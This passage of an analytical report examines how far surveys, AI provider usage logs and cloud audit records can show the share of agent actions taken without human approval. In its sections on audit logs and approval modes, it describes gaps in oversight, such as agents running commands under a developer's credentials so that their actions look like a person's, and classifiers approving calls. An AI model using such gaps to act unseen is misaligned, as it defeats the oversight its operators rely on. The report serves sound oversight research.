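### How wording moves the answers

The same engineers can seem more or less willing to hand over control depending on the question. In Pulumi's survey, 19% let agents change production autonomously, but only 12% described their AI monitoring as fully autonomous. Another 31% said it fixes problems with approval, 37% said it suggests fixes, and 20% said it only raises alerts. The two results are compatible, because monitoring is a narrower job and a system that sometimes asks permission is not "fully" autonomous.

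The percentages may also be shares of different groups. Only 64% of Pulumi's respondents use AI for monitoring, yet the four answers about its autonomy add up to 100%, with no option for people who don't use it. If only users answered, the 12% is about 8% of all respondents.

Pulumi's respondents also use "auto-remediation" loosely. When asked what they use AI monitoring for, 45% chose auto-remediation. About the same share, 43%, have monitoring that remediates at all, and most of those wait for a person's approval. The 45% is therefore several times the share whose monitoring makes repairs without approval.

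Pulumi labels one of its survey results in two incompatible ways. It first presents the result as the share of infrastructure work that agents do, with 45% of respondents answering half or more. Further down the page, it presents the same distribution as the share of infrastructure code that AI generates. Infrastructure code is text that describes the servers and networks an organisation wants, and it changes nothing until a person or a pipeline applies it, so under the second label the result measures only drafting.

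The second label is hard to believe. If the distribution describes code, 97% of the respondents have at least some that AI generated, yet only 29% use AI to write infrastructure code. The first label fits better, but "work" could include code review, which is the most common use of AI in the survey (70%) and doesn't change a system.

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026), a case study of one software organisation, reports a still larger effect. An employee interviewed colleagues by video between July and September 2026, using questionnaires that varied between teams. On one form, 32 of 33 respondents selected at least one thing that their AI agent could do, such as editing files, running commands or opening changes for review. On another form, with a choice of levels of human control, 1 of 10 respondents reported unsupervised execution, 3 reported execution with approval, 2 said no and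 4 were unsure.

The same company could truthfully report that 97% of respondents have agents that can execute actions, or that 10% have agents that do so unsupervised. Verì does not combine the two results, because an agent's ability to act does not show how closely it is supervised. Opening a change for review even implies that a person will look at it. The forms also went to different teams, so the gap may not be due to wording alone. A result based on ten respondents also shifts by ten points if one person answers differently.

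Four out of ten answers were "unsure", compared with only 1% of Darktrace's respondents when asked about their SOC. Pulumi listed no "unsure" option in its published results for the question about production. Engineers who don't know how an agent's permissions work will still pick an answer if the form requires one, and saying that approval is required is the respectable choice.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), from the training organisation SANS, reports that 7% of practitioners who use AI for security call their deployment "fully autonomous", which the survey form explained as operating with very little oversight. The other options were experimental, early production, mature production and mission-critical, which describe how established or important a system is. A mature system can also act alone, but respondents had to choose one description, so the 7% probably understates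 the share of deployments that are autonomous. As a share of all 536 respondents, the figure would be between 5% and 6%.

### Willingness and practice

Several widely quoted percentages measure what people would accept. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), a preview of a survey with 1,396 respondents, says that a consensus on autonomy has "already happened", citing the 80% who are comfortable with high or full autonomy on production networks and the 24% who endorse full autonomy with no human oversight. Respondents can be comfortable with full autonomy without running any system that has it.

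It is also unclear what the 80% are comfortable with. Cisco's respondents named approval gates among their conditions for trusting AI, so some of them may consider a system "highly autonomous" even if it waits for a person's approval. Cisco does not give the question's wording or say when the survey was run. Its closest figure on actual practice is that 51% of organisations using AI have agentic AI in production, but this does not show whether the agents need approval. Later in the same document, Cisco describes the 51% as a share of all organisations.

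Spacelift's *2026 Infrastructure Automation Report* (2026) has a similar problem. Spacelift sells a platform for managing infrastructure code, and the research firm Panterra Group surveyed 406 IT decision makers in North America for the report. Spacelift reports that 76% are willing to apply AI-generated code for Terraform, a common infrastructure tool, to production with little or no scrutiny. On the same page, Spacelift treats this willingness as evidence that unreviewed AI code has "fully penetrated" infrastructure.

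The trade-press article *Survey Surfaces Rise in IT Incidents Attributable to AI Coding Tools* splits the 76% into two groups. A third of teams "would" apply the code without any review, and a further 43% "only conduct a minimal review". This wording describes willingness for the first group and practice for the second, but Spacelift presents the combined figure as willingness.

Spacelift words one figure as current practice, reporting that 78% of organisations use AI to generate infrastructure code without review. That is hard to reconcile with the 33% who would apply such code unreviewed, unless most of the 78% review it later, before it goes live. The words "without review" may also be a mistake, because when Spacelift breaks the figure down by maturity, it describes the results (86% for the most advanced group and 69% for the least) only as using AI to generate the code.

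Even if every answer described actual practice, these surveys would be weak evidence about the share of actions taken without human approval. An engineer who applies AI-written code without reading it has still performed the action, so it does not count as unapproved. Spacelift's figures are about how carefully engineers check the code, which matters a great deal for safety but is different from whether a human approved the action.

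In surveys that cover both willingness and practice, willingness is much more common. In Pulumi's survey, 63% of respondents trust AI agents to make production changes, but 19% let them do so autonomously. In Bromiley's, 37% are confident in AI decisions about incident response without human interaction, but 7% have fully autonomous deployments. Bromiley describes this confidence as willingness to let AI act without review, which goes further than the question SANS asked. Neither gap is an exact measure, because the paired questions also differ in other ways. Still, both gaps are large enough that a willingness figure should not replace a missing practice figure.

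### Leaders and staff

In Darktrace's survey, 18% of CISOs put their SOC at the highest level of autonomy, compared with 15% of IT managers, 9% of security architects and 9% of threat analysts. The gap was wider at the lower end, where 27% of threat analysts and 5% of CISOs said that AI only makes recommendations.

The headline 14% therefore depends on who answered the survey. According to its methodology page, Darktrace recruited mostly leaders: 29% were executives such as CIOs and CISOs, 47% were directors, managers or team leads, and only 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders. These and the other role shares add up to 112%, so some people may appear under two roles. A sample made up mainly of analysts would have produced a headline nearer 9%, but that figure is uncertain because it represents only about 11 of the roughly 123 people in that group (8% of 1,540 respondents).

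Darktrace thinks the leaders wrongly believe that their organisations have deployed the most advanced technology, and that practitioners have a more realistic view. This is plausible, but the data can't establish it. Darktrace does not report pairing CISOs with analysts from the same company, so the CISOs may work at companies with more automation. Analysts may also know less than CISOs about how much is automated, since an automatic containment that works never reaches their queue. Asking both people in each organisation the same question, and then checking the product settings, would settle it.

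*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a similar gap between 444 practitioners and a separate group of 69 leaders. Of the leaders, 59% say that management pays close attention to hiring and retention in the SOC, compared with 32% of practitioners. The question is not about automation, but it shows leaders giving a rosier account of their SOCs on another subject. Crowley treats the two groups as describing the same organisation, but does not report that their members work at the same places. With 69 leaders, the margin of error on the 27-point gap would be about 12 points even if the samples were random, so the groups probably differ, but by an uncertain amount.

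Bromiley offers a cleaner comparison, because SANS asked leaders and practitioners the same question about managing AI risk. Half of the 57 leaders reported a formal programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley calls the gap a real difference in perception. Differences in question wording can't explain the gap, but the margin of error for groups of these sizes is about 14 points, as large as the gap itself.

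Leaders sometimes describe their organisations' use of AI as less advanced than practitioners do. In the same survey, 11% of practitioners using AI called it mission-critical, but only one leader did. Correcting every executive's answer downwards by a fixed amount would therefore be a mistake.

### What SOCs know about their own AI

The SANS SOC survey, now in its tenth year, is the longest-running survey on this subject, but Crowley's published report contains no question about whether AI acts with or without approval. The closest questions cover whether AI is part of a defined workflow and how automated threat hunting is. Threat hunting means searching data for intruders that no alert has caught, so it changes nothing by itself. SANS planned to release the anonymised responses, but they can't show how often AI acts without approval because SANS didn't ask respondents about it.

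The workflow question helps explain why answers about approval are unreliable. Crowley reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined SOC workflow. The other 43% use it outside one, often as individuals, without shared rules or checks. Most of this use is probably advisory, such as an analyst asking a chatbot to explain a log entry. However, a manager asked what AI may do "in your SOC" can describe the official tools but has little basis for describing the rest.

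SOCs also don't usually count the actions taken without human approval. The number of incidents handled has been the most reported metric in every year of the survey, and 70% of respondents named it in 2026. Crowley complains that this measures how busy a SOC is. It doesn't show who contained the incidents or whether anyone approved the steps. Infrastructure teams don't appear to have better data. According to *Survey Surfaces Rise in IT Incidents Attributable to AI Coding Tools*, only 15% of Spacelift's respondents track how much AI-generated code moves through their pipelines, and 20% track the error rate of AI-generated changes.

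People answering these surveys are therefore mostly relying on memory or policy rather than measured data. This affects questions about permission least, because a manager may well know what the settings allow. Teleport's question about frequency is harder to answer accurately, because a leader would need a record of every AI change and whether anyone oversaw it. Seven percent of respondents said they didn't know.

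### Sampling error and sponsors

If the research firm that interviewed Teleport's 205 leaders had drawn them at random from everyone in such jobs, the usual 95% margin of error on the 43% would be

1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 205) ≈ 0.068

or about ±7 points. The true share would then probably lie between 36% and 50%. The formula covers only the luck of the draw, and it assumes that every eligible person had the same chance of taking part.

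Teleport commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview people who define, approve or own infrastructure security platforms at organisations with at least 500 employees. It does not describe random sampling or say how the firm found the interviewees or how many people refused. In a press release, Teleport calls the conversations "qualitative interviews", which researchers normally use to learn how people think about a subject rather than to estimate a percentage.

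Unequal chances of taking part can do more damage than the margin of error. Let q be the true share of leaders whose AI systems make such changes at least monthly, and suppose those leaders are r times as likely as the others to end up in the sample. The survey will then show, on average,

rq / (rq + 1 − q)

A survey result of about 43% could come from a true share of 27% if r is 2, or 60% if r is one half. Both true shares are far outside the ±7-point margin of error. Interviewing 2,000 people would cut that margin to about ±2 points but would not reduce this distortion, so a large sponsored survey looks more trustworthy than it is.

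Nobody knows r for Teleport's survey. Leaders who have had trouble with AI may be keener to discuss it by telephone, which would push the result up, but those with the least control over their systems may prefer not to talk, which would push it down. For surveys of AI users in general, upward bias seems more likely. Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* acknowledges in a footnote that its adoption figures may look high because it deliberately sampled developers and other technical staff, who are the most likely to be working with new tools. All 536 of Bromiley's respondents confirmed that their organisations were using AI or planning to, so the sample should have excluded firms that had decided against it.

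Sponsors also influence the results after the interviews, through the labels they choose. Teleport reports in one place that 92% of respondents have near-term AI initiatives in infrastructure, and in another that the 92% have moved past pilots into "full-scale operational deployment". An initiative planned for next quarter would fit only the first description. Independent coverage can repeat such inflation. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) discloses that Prophet commissioned the survey and that the figures are self-reported, but it puts AI use in the SOC at 96%, which includes the 56% who were still evaluating or piloting it.

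The survey sponsors have different commercial interests, and each draws a conclusion that suits the product it sells. Darktrace uses its low figure to argue that waiting for human confirmation delays the response and that taking people out of the loop would save time. Teleport uses its high figure to argue for tighter control over what AI systems can reach. Pulumi, whose own agent waits for approval before it touches production, reports that a person still signs off. This does not prove that any sponsor skewed the answers, but averaging the surveys would not cancel out any bias, because the sponsors asked different people about different things.

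## Usage data from an AI model provider

The company that supplies an AI agent's model receives a record of every step the agent requests, whereas a manager may not know how often the agent acts without approval. To read a file, run a command or send an email, the model issues a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses these records to estimate how often a person is involved. Tool calls are closer to actions than closed cases or survey answers are, though many only read data.

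### How Anthropic labelled tool calls

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which thousands of customers build products on its Claude models. It studied each call separately because it had no reliable way to link a customer's requests into one session. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the data, so they had Claude label it. Claude assessed each call's context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, then judged whether a person was involved and scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The autonomy scale runs from following a person's explicit instructions to operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters, averaged each cluster's scores and checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

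By these labels, 73% of calls had a human in the loop in some way. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard made 80% of the calls, and 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible.

The last two figures are less reassuring than they look. Restricted permissions count as a safeguard, so an agent that can write to only one folder falls within the 80% even if nobody is watching it. The 0.8% is low partly because the sample includes calls that only read data, which leave nothing to undo. It still amounts to about 8,000 calls, and reversible actions can also do harm. If an agent wrongly shuts down a server, for example, customers lose service until an engineer restarts it.

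Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Labelling error could also account for some of the gap. Claude judged both complexity and human involvement from the same text, and it sometimes mistook human-written text for human involvement. Anthropic gives the example of an agent moderating a user's message. Moderation is often a simple task, and every moderation call contains something a person wrote. If such errors are more common on simple tasks, they overstate the 87% figure for simple tasks by more than the 67% figure for complex ones.

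### What the remaining 27% can show

In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involved. It mostly erred by overstating human involvement, so Anthropic treats its estimates of that involvement as upper bounds. About 27% of the sampled calls fell outside the human-in-the-loop group. If Claude labelled all of those "no human", then at least about 27% of the sampled calls had no person involved. How far the true figure exceeds 27% is unclear, because Anthropic says in one footnote that Claude "sometimes" found people who weren't there and in another that it "often" overestimated their involvement.

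This lower limit assumes that the results of the manual checks, which used internal data, also hold for customers' traffic, which may look quite different. It also assumes that the 27% excludes calls for which Claude answered "not inferable". If it includes them, the limit is lower.

The third assumption is that the conversations Claude labels show all human involvement. A customer's software can ask an employee to confirm a model's tool call before it runs, and the employee's click may not appear in the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that people may review an agent's work downstream, where it cannot see them. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the involvement visible in Anthropic's records, and total involvement could be higher.

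Even if all three assumptions hold, 27% is not the unapproved share. Anthropic's category "in the loop in some way" covers much more than actions that wait for a person's approval. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a program and then lets it make fifty edits is involved in all fifty, but may not have approved any of them individually.

Calls that only read data are just as much of a problem for the estimate. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 calls change something and the other 600 only read. If the 270 calls without a person are all reads, people may have approved every change, which would make the unapproved share of changes zero. If all 270 are changes, the unapproved share is at least 67.5%, and it reaches 100% if nobody specifically approved the other 130 changes.

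In August, Anthropic described a pilot in which outside researchers used the same tool as its staff to ask their own questions about Claude usage data. It warned that such results are sensitive to how a question is worded, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. A question about whether a human is "in the loop" seems especially prone to this problem, because people in the field use the phrase in several ways.

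Still, model-labelled data has an advantage over a survey because it comes from applying the same questions to what agents did across thousands of customers, without relying on anyone's memory.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic can study approval more closely in Claude Code, its coding agent, because it can follow whole sessions there. At the time of the February study, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

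More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Full auto-approval is a standing authorisation, so every action in those sessions counts as unapproved, even if the user is watching closely. But the percentages are shares of sessions, not actions. If 40% of sessions run on auto-approval and contain, on average, twice as many actions as the others, they account for 57% of all actions. Auto-approved sessions plausibly do contain more actions, because the agent doesn't have to stop for permission.

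Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in the form of oversight. New users check each action beforehand and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of software developers, gives this some support. It identifies four forms of oversight work, including planning with the agent and monitoring it in real time. Interview questions about what developers did before, during and after a run shaped these categories, but participants distinguished planning from monitoring without prompting.

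The usage data cannot show whether experienced users supervise agents well, because a turn without an interruption looks the same whether the user watched every line or was away. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users don't intervene.

Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

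The difference between new and experienced users may also arise partly because heavy users were readier to use auto-approval from the start. The auto-approval data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Following the same users over time would show how much each person's use of auto-approval changed.

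Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This shows that people can hand over more work without intervening more often. Interruptions per turn rose among customers, but the two findings are compatible because one is measured per session and the other per turn.

Close involvement doesn't guarantee independent judgement. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour particular options. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent's preference, they would have matched it at most about half the time. These were choices about how to analyse data, so the 86% does not directly measure how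 people respond to a request to restart a server.

Anthropic uses its interpretation to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The argument may be right, but Anthropic sells the agents that such rules would slow down, and its data does not show how many harmful actions each form of oversight prevents. Either way, the share of actions taken without approval rises as users switch from approving each action to monitoring the agent.

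### The nearest cases to cloud and security work

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in the February sample, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. That half may include some cloud changes, but ordinary file edits probably far outnumber them. The sample contains only calls made by Claude, so it leaves out the autoscalers and fixed playbooks that make many changes without human approval.

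Two of the clusters Anthropic describes resemble cloud operations. Agents in the first deploy bug fixes and patches to production web applications, with an average risk of 3.6 and an average autonomy of 4.8. Agents in the second run automated system health checks, with an average risk of 1.1 and an average autonomy of 8.0. The health checks mostly read data, so they probably contribute little to the share of actions taken without human approval.

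Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, so the average of 4.8 for production deployments does not mean that people approved about half of them. The average can also hide very different practices, since it would still be 4.8 if half the deployments scored 2 and half scored 7.6. The published examples show clusters at the extremes of risk or autonomy, so they are a poor guide to typical cloud work.

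The security examples are less like the work of a security operations center (SOC). They include stealing credentials and planting backdoors in software, and Anthropic believes that many of these calls come from evaluations. Its labels do not distinguish tests from production, so an agent that disables an account in a training exercise would look much like one that locks out a real employee.

In cloud work, it is particularly common for a person to review an agent's work at a later step. An agent may work unwatched while editing the code that describes a company's servers, and an engineer may then approve the edit before a pipeline applies it. The edit looks autonomous in Anthropic's data, although a person specifically approved the change to the servers.

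Long tasks also count more than short ones because Anthropic sampled individual calls. If nine agents each restart one server with a person's approval and a tenth makes 91 file edits alone, 91% of the calls involve no human, but only one of the ten agents works without a person. Complex tasks tend to need more calls and have less human involvement, so the 73% probably understates the share of tasks in which a person takes part.

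### Later data from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions devoted mainly to operating software rose from 14% to 21%. This category covers deploying and configuring software, running pipelines and monitoring systems, so it is closer to cloud operations than anything in the February breakdown. But it combines changes with monitoring, and Anthropic does not report that the systems were in production.

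In the sessions the June study examined, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Users can approve commands that Claude chose, so the other 80% is not the share of actions taken without approval. Each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude on average, so a person who only writes prompts makes far fewer decisions than the number of actions Claude takes.

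Anthropic checked some of the June labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. Labels for who made a decision are harder to verify because no comparable record exists. The study also left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. This would exclude most agents that run unattended on a schedule.

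Claude Code's approval settings have changed since the February study. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several individual and team plans began running in auto mode by default on 14 August. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made the change partly because users were accepting 97% of permission prompts. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user for approval.

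Calls that a classifier allows count as unapproved because no person decided to allow them. If Anthropic repeated its February measurement and counted auto mode as auto-approval, the rate for new users would be much higher simply because the default had changed, so it would no longer be a good measure of trust.

Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules broad enough to let almost any command run without a prompt. A session that isn't on full auto-approval can therefore still contain many actions run without approval, which the February figures of 20% and 40% would not include. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so Claude Code's overall approval rate may differ from the rate for those changes.

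People would find it hard to review everything where agents do most of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, though, and agents' hours do not measure how many systems they changed.

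### Other providers and public tools

OpenAI has published similar usage data for Codex, its own agent for coding and office work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 60.3% of Codex turns in a week of June used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures measure how much work people hand over but not how much of it they approve, since someone running three agents at once might approve every command or none.

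Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that AI edits per developer nearly tripled from the first week of January, while the median size of a proposed code change more than doubled. Bigger changes may be harder to review, but a count of edits doesn't show whether anyone approved them.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates usage without relying on a provider's private records. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The study sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something outside the model, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Stein then estimated usage from download counts for 3,854 of the servers. The estimated share of usage from action tools rose from 27%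 to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

Stein separates reading from acting, which Anthropic's 73% figure does not, but the two results cannot be combined. Stein counts downloads and does not observe whether agents then use the tools. General-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove the growth in action tools, but an agent can use such a tool just to read a web page. Software tools also account for 90% of downloads, so cloud and security work is again hard to separate from ordinary programming. Public listings omit companies' private tools for managing their own servers. A count of tools also cannot measure approval because, as Stein notes, an agent's autonomy depends on how its operator configures it.

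## Cloud audit logs: who or what acted

A cloud provider's audit log covers requests from every kind of caller, including engineers, deployment pipelines, autoscalers and AI agents, while an AI provider's records cover only what its own models request. The audit log therefore comes closest to a complete count of cloud actions, which is the denominator for the unapproved share. The numerator, the number of actions taken without human approval, is much harder to get because a person and a program can leave identical records.

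### What a record contains

AWS calls its audit log CloudTrail. The log holds a separate record, or event, for each request, and AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists the fields. This simplified, invented record describes the deletion of a server:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 12 November 2026, 02:14 UTC | When AWS completed the request |
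| `eventName` | `TerminateInstances` | The request was to delete a server |
| `userIdentity`: type | `AssumedRole` | The caller was using a role |
| `userIdentity`: role and session name | `Developer/maria.lopez` | The developer role, in a session named after Maria Lopez |
| `userIdentity`: `invokedBy` | Absent | No AWS service made the request |
| `sourceIPAddress` | 203.0.113.25 | The network address the request came from |
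| `userAgent` | `aws-cli/2.13.5` | The caller used AWS's command-line program |
| `readOnly` | `false` | The request was to change something |

A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. Engineers, pipelines and scripts all use roles, so when the identity type is a role, it is hard to tell whether a person or a program acted.

Maria may have typed the deletion command herself or started a script that contained it. An AI agent on her laptop may also have written the command and run it, with or without her approval. The time is little help, because 02:14 UTC is early evening in California, when she could still have been working. The deletion counts as unapproved if the agent ran it without her approval but not if she typed it, and the log record would be the same in both cases.

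### Sorting changes by their source

Before sorting the events, an analyst has to reduce the log to completed changes by keeping events where `readOnly` is false and dropping those with an error code, since a refused request normally changes nothing. When one action involves two AWS accounts, each account gets its own event, and a shared identifier lets the analyst count the action once.

The `readOnly` field is not fully reliable. *Detecting Manual AWS Actions* (Tetelman, 2024) lists more than 100 event types that a security team filters out of its alerts. Many of these events, such as viewing a billing dashboard, only read data, but AWS labels them as changes. Others, such as starting a data-processing job, do change something but were too routine for an alert. A measurement study would need to separate the two kinds.

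The analyst can then apply four tests in order, stopping at the first match:

1. An AI agent made the change if `invokedBy` contains the name of an AWS-managed agent server, or if the customer gives its agents their own role or tag. This test has to come first, because a change made through an agent server also carries a developer's role and the name of an AWS service. The test misses agents that work under a person's ordinary credentials.

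2. Conventional automation made the change if `invokedBy` names an AWS service, such as EC2 Auto Scaling, and the identity belongs to that service. It also did so if the role belongs to one of the customer's own scripts. The test fails when a service is finishing work that someone else started. For example, an engineer may submit a template to CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building infrastructure from code. If CloudFormation then creates the servers under a role of its own, the event looks like automation that nobody prompted. A script's role also does not reveal whether the script follows fixed rules or asks an AI model what to do.

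3. A deployment pipeline made the change if `webIdFederationData` names the pipeline's identity provider, or if only the pipeline uses the role. The test fails for pipelines that use long-lived access keys. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2025), a study of customers' systems by a company that sells monitoring software, found such keys at 58% of organisations that use AWS with GitHub's pipeline service. To recognise these pipelines, Datadog also had to check whether requests came from GitHub's network addresses. The user agent is a poor substitute, because Terraform can run in a pipeline or on an engineer's laptop.

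4. A person at a console made the change if the user agent or `sessionCredentialFromConsole` points to the web console and the session name belongs to an employee. AWS includes `sessionCredentialFromConsole` only in some cases, so its absence does not rule out the console. The test also fails if an AI agent is controlling the employee's browser.

Maria's record passes none of these tests. Tetelman would count it as manual. At Tetelman's employer, staff could reach AWS only through the company's sign-in system, which set the session name to their email address. Any change made under an email address triggered an alert, whether it came from the console or the command line. The rule was sensible in 2024, but it may now count an AI agent's commands as a person's.

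It is safer to put such events in an "undetermined" group and report its size. Some changes by outside suppliers belong there too. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, when a supplier acts under temporary delegated access, the record includes its account number. The account number identifies the company but not whether its staff or its software acted.

### How AWS marks AI agents

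In 2026, AWS gave its customers a way to recognise some agent activity. It works through MCP servers, which connect agents to other software. When an agent sends a request to an AWS-managed server, the server forwards it to the relevant AWS service with the user's credentials. AWS previewed four such servers in late 2025. The broadest can call more than 15,000 operations, and AWS (2026) released it for general use on 6 May.

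The managed servers add two markers to each request they forward. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any of the servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains that server's name. The markers are mainly for permission rules. For instance, a company can let a developer delete files directly but refuse the same deletion when it comes through one of these servers.

AWS leaves the field that marks these requests out of ordinary CloudTrail logs, but the server's name still appears in `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent`. AWS also classifies the forwarded calls as data events, a category that customers have to switch on. A company that hasn't done so could find no marked calls even if its engineers use the servers every day.

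This classification also complicates the rule that data-plane changes don't count as actions. The analyst has to keep the marked calls and use `eventName` to decide which of them changed the control plane, because discarding all data events would discard every marked call.

One action can also be counted twice. AWS documents that the agent's call to the server produces its own event, named `CallTool`, in addition to the event for the forwarded request. If the agent launches a new server, only the launch should count.

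Companies that run their own MCP servers have to add tags themselves. AWS gives the example of the tag `AccessType` with the value `AI`. In CloudTrail, the tag appears in the event where the MCP server assumes a role, and the analyst has to use the session name to find the changes that followed. If two sessions have the same name, the analyst may match changes to the wrong one.

An agent that runs ordinary commands with a developer's credentials has no marker identifying it as an agent. This may be common. AWS observed in May that agents without its server tend to use the command line when asked to build infrastructure, but it gave no figure.

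Marked events therefore give a lower bound on agent activity. Suppose a company's log contains 10,000 changes in a month:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Person at a console | 500 |
| Deployment pipeline | 3,000 |
| Conventional automation | 4,000 |
| AI agent, marked | 200 |
| Undetermined | 2,300 |

Agents made at least 2% of the changes. If they also made all the undetermined ones, their share is 25%, and it is higher if some agents were working through pipelines or a browser.

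The marker records only that a request came through an agent server, so a fixed script that sent its requests that way would also be marked. There would be little reason to write such a script, but the lower bound depends on these scripts being rare.

The number of marked events can also rise without the agents doing any more work. For example, it might go from 200 to 2,000 if the company moves its agents from the command line to AWS's servers. The undetermined group should shrink by a similar amount, which is another reason to report its size.

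Unmarked events include actions by autoscalers, pipelines and agents on the command line, so the markers don't separate AI-driven from human-initiated actions as cleanly as AWS suggests. A developer may also have approved an agent's request before it reached the server, so a marked event didn't necessarily lack approval.

### Agent identities on Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft and Google have given agents their own identities. Microsoft says the audit logs in Entra ID, its identity service, cover operations that an agent's identity initiates or performs. Entra ID's sign-in logs also have an `isAgent` filter. For some agents, Microsoft records a parent identity, which links a running copy of the agent to whatever created it.

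Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing monitoring rules do not recognise the new agent types. A company that hasn't updated its rules could therefore undercount agents that are already in its logs.

Sign-ins are also a poor measure of actions, because one sign-in may lead to a hundred changes or none. Changes to Azure servers and networks appear in a separate activity log, so the analyst has to match its entries to sign-ins. In 2024, Datadog could not study deployment tools on Azure because the activity log did not include the user agent.

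Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes agent identity as a new type of identity, distinct from people and from service accounts, which ordinary software uses. Google Cloud says that different programs do not share an agent identity by default, and that an agent can act for itself or for a user. Google Cloud's documented log format has fields for the caller and for delegated authority, so an analyst could in principle trace a change to both the agent and the user.

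An agent with its own identity should be recognisable however it sends its requests, including from the command line. AWS's automatic markers cover only one route, but customers can get a similar result by giving each agent its own role. None of this helps identify an agent that a developer starts on a laptop under their own account, so on all three clouds its changes can look like the developer's.

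### Telemetry on changes made by hand

Datadog found from customers' CloudTrail logs that at least 38% of organisations changed production systems by hand through the AWS console in March 2025. Its report covered thousands of cloud environments, but Datadog did not say how many organisations this figure was based on.

Datadog looked for nine types of event, such as launching a server or opening a network to incoming traffic. It counted an organisation if at least one of these events had happened through the console in every AWS account the organisation monitored with Datadog. Datadog assumed that each organisation monitors at least one production account, so console changes in every account would include a change in production.

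Requiring a change in every account makes the estimate conservative. An organisation with ten accounts and console changes in nine of them does not count, even if all nine are in production. The assumption about production accounts could raise the estimate, because an organisation that monitors only test accounts could count by mistake.

Datadog recognised console activity using a method by Tetelman, probably the one first published in *Detecting Manual AWS Console Actions* (Tetelman, 2019). That method matched user-agent strings. Tetelman later called it misguided because no list of strings would cover the whole console or keep up with changes to it. The 2024 replacement relies on a company's naming convention for sessions, which Datadog could not expect all its customers to share.

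The 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* also reported at least 38%, but over 14 days instead of a month. A longer period gives each organisation more chances to make a console change, so if nothing else differed between the editions, the unchanged percentage would suggest that console changes had become less common. However, Datadog's customers or the console's user-agent strings may also have changed.

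Datadog also found that 80% of organisations on AWS used an infrastructure-as-code tool, such as Terraform. Since 80% and 38% add up to 118%, at least 18% must do both.

Like the survey results, the 38% is a share of organisations, not changes. The number of changes made by each route would be far more useful here. Datadog could probably get it from the same logs but did not publish it.

Even that number would not give the unapproved share, because reviewers have approved many of the pipeline changes.

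### Automation inside the provider

Customers' logs also leave out changes that the cloud provider makes to its own systems. An AWS outage in October 2025 showed how important these changes can be. It began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

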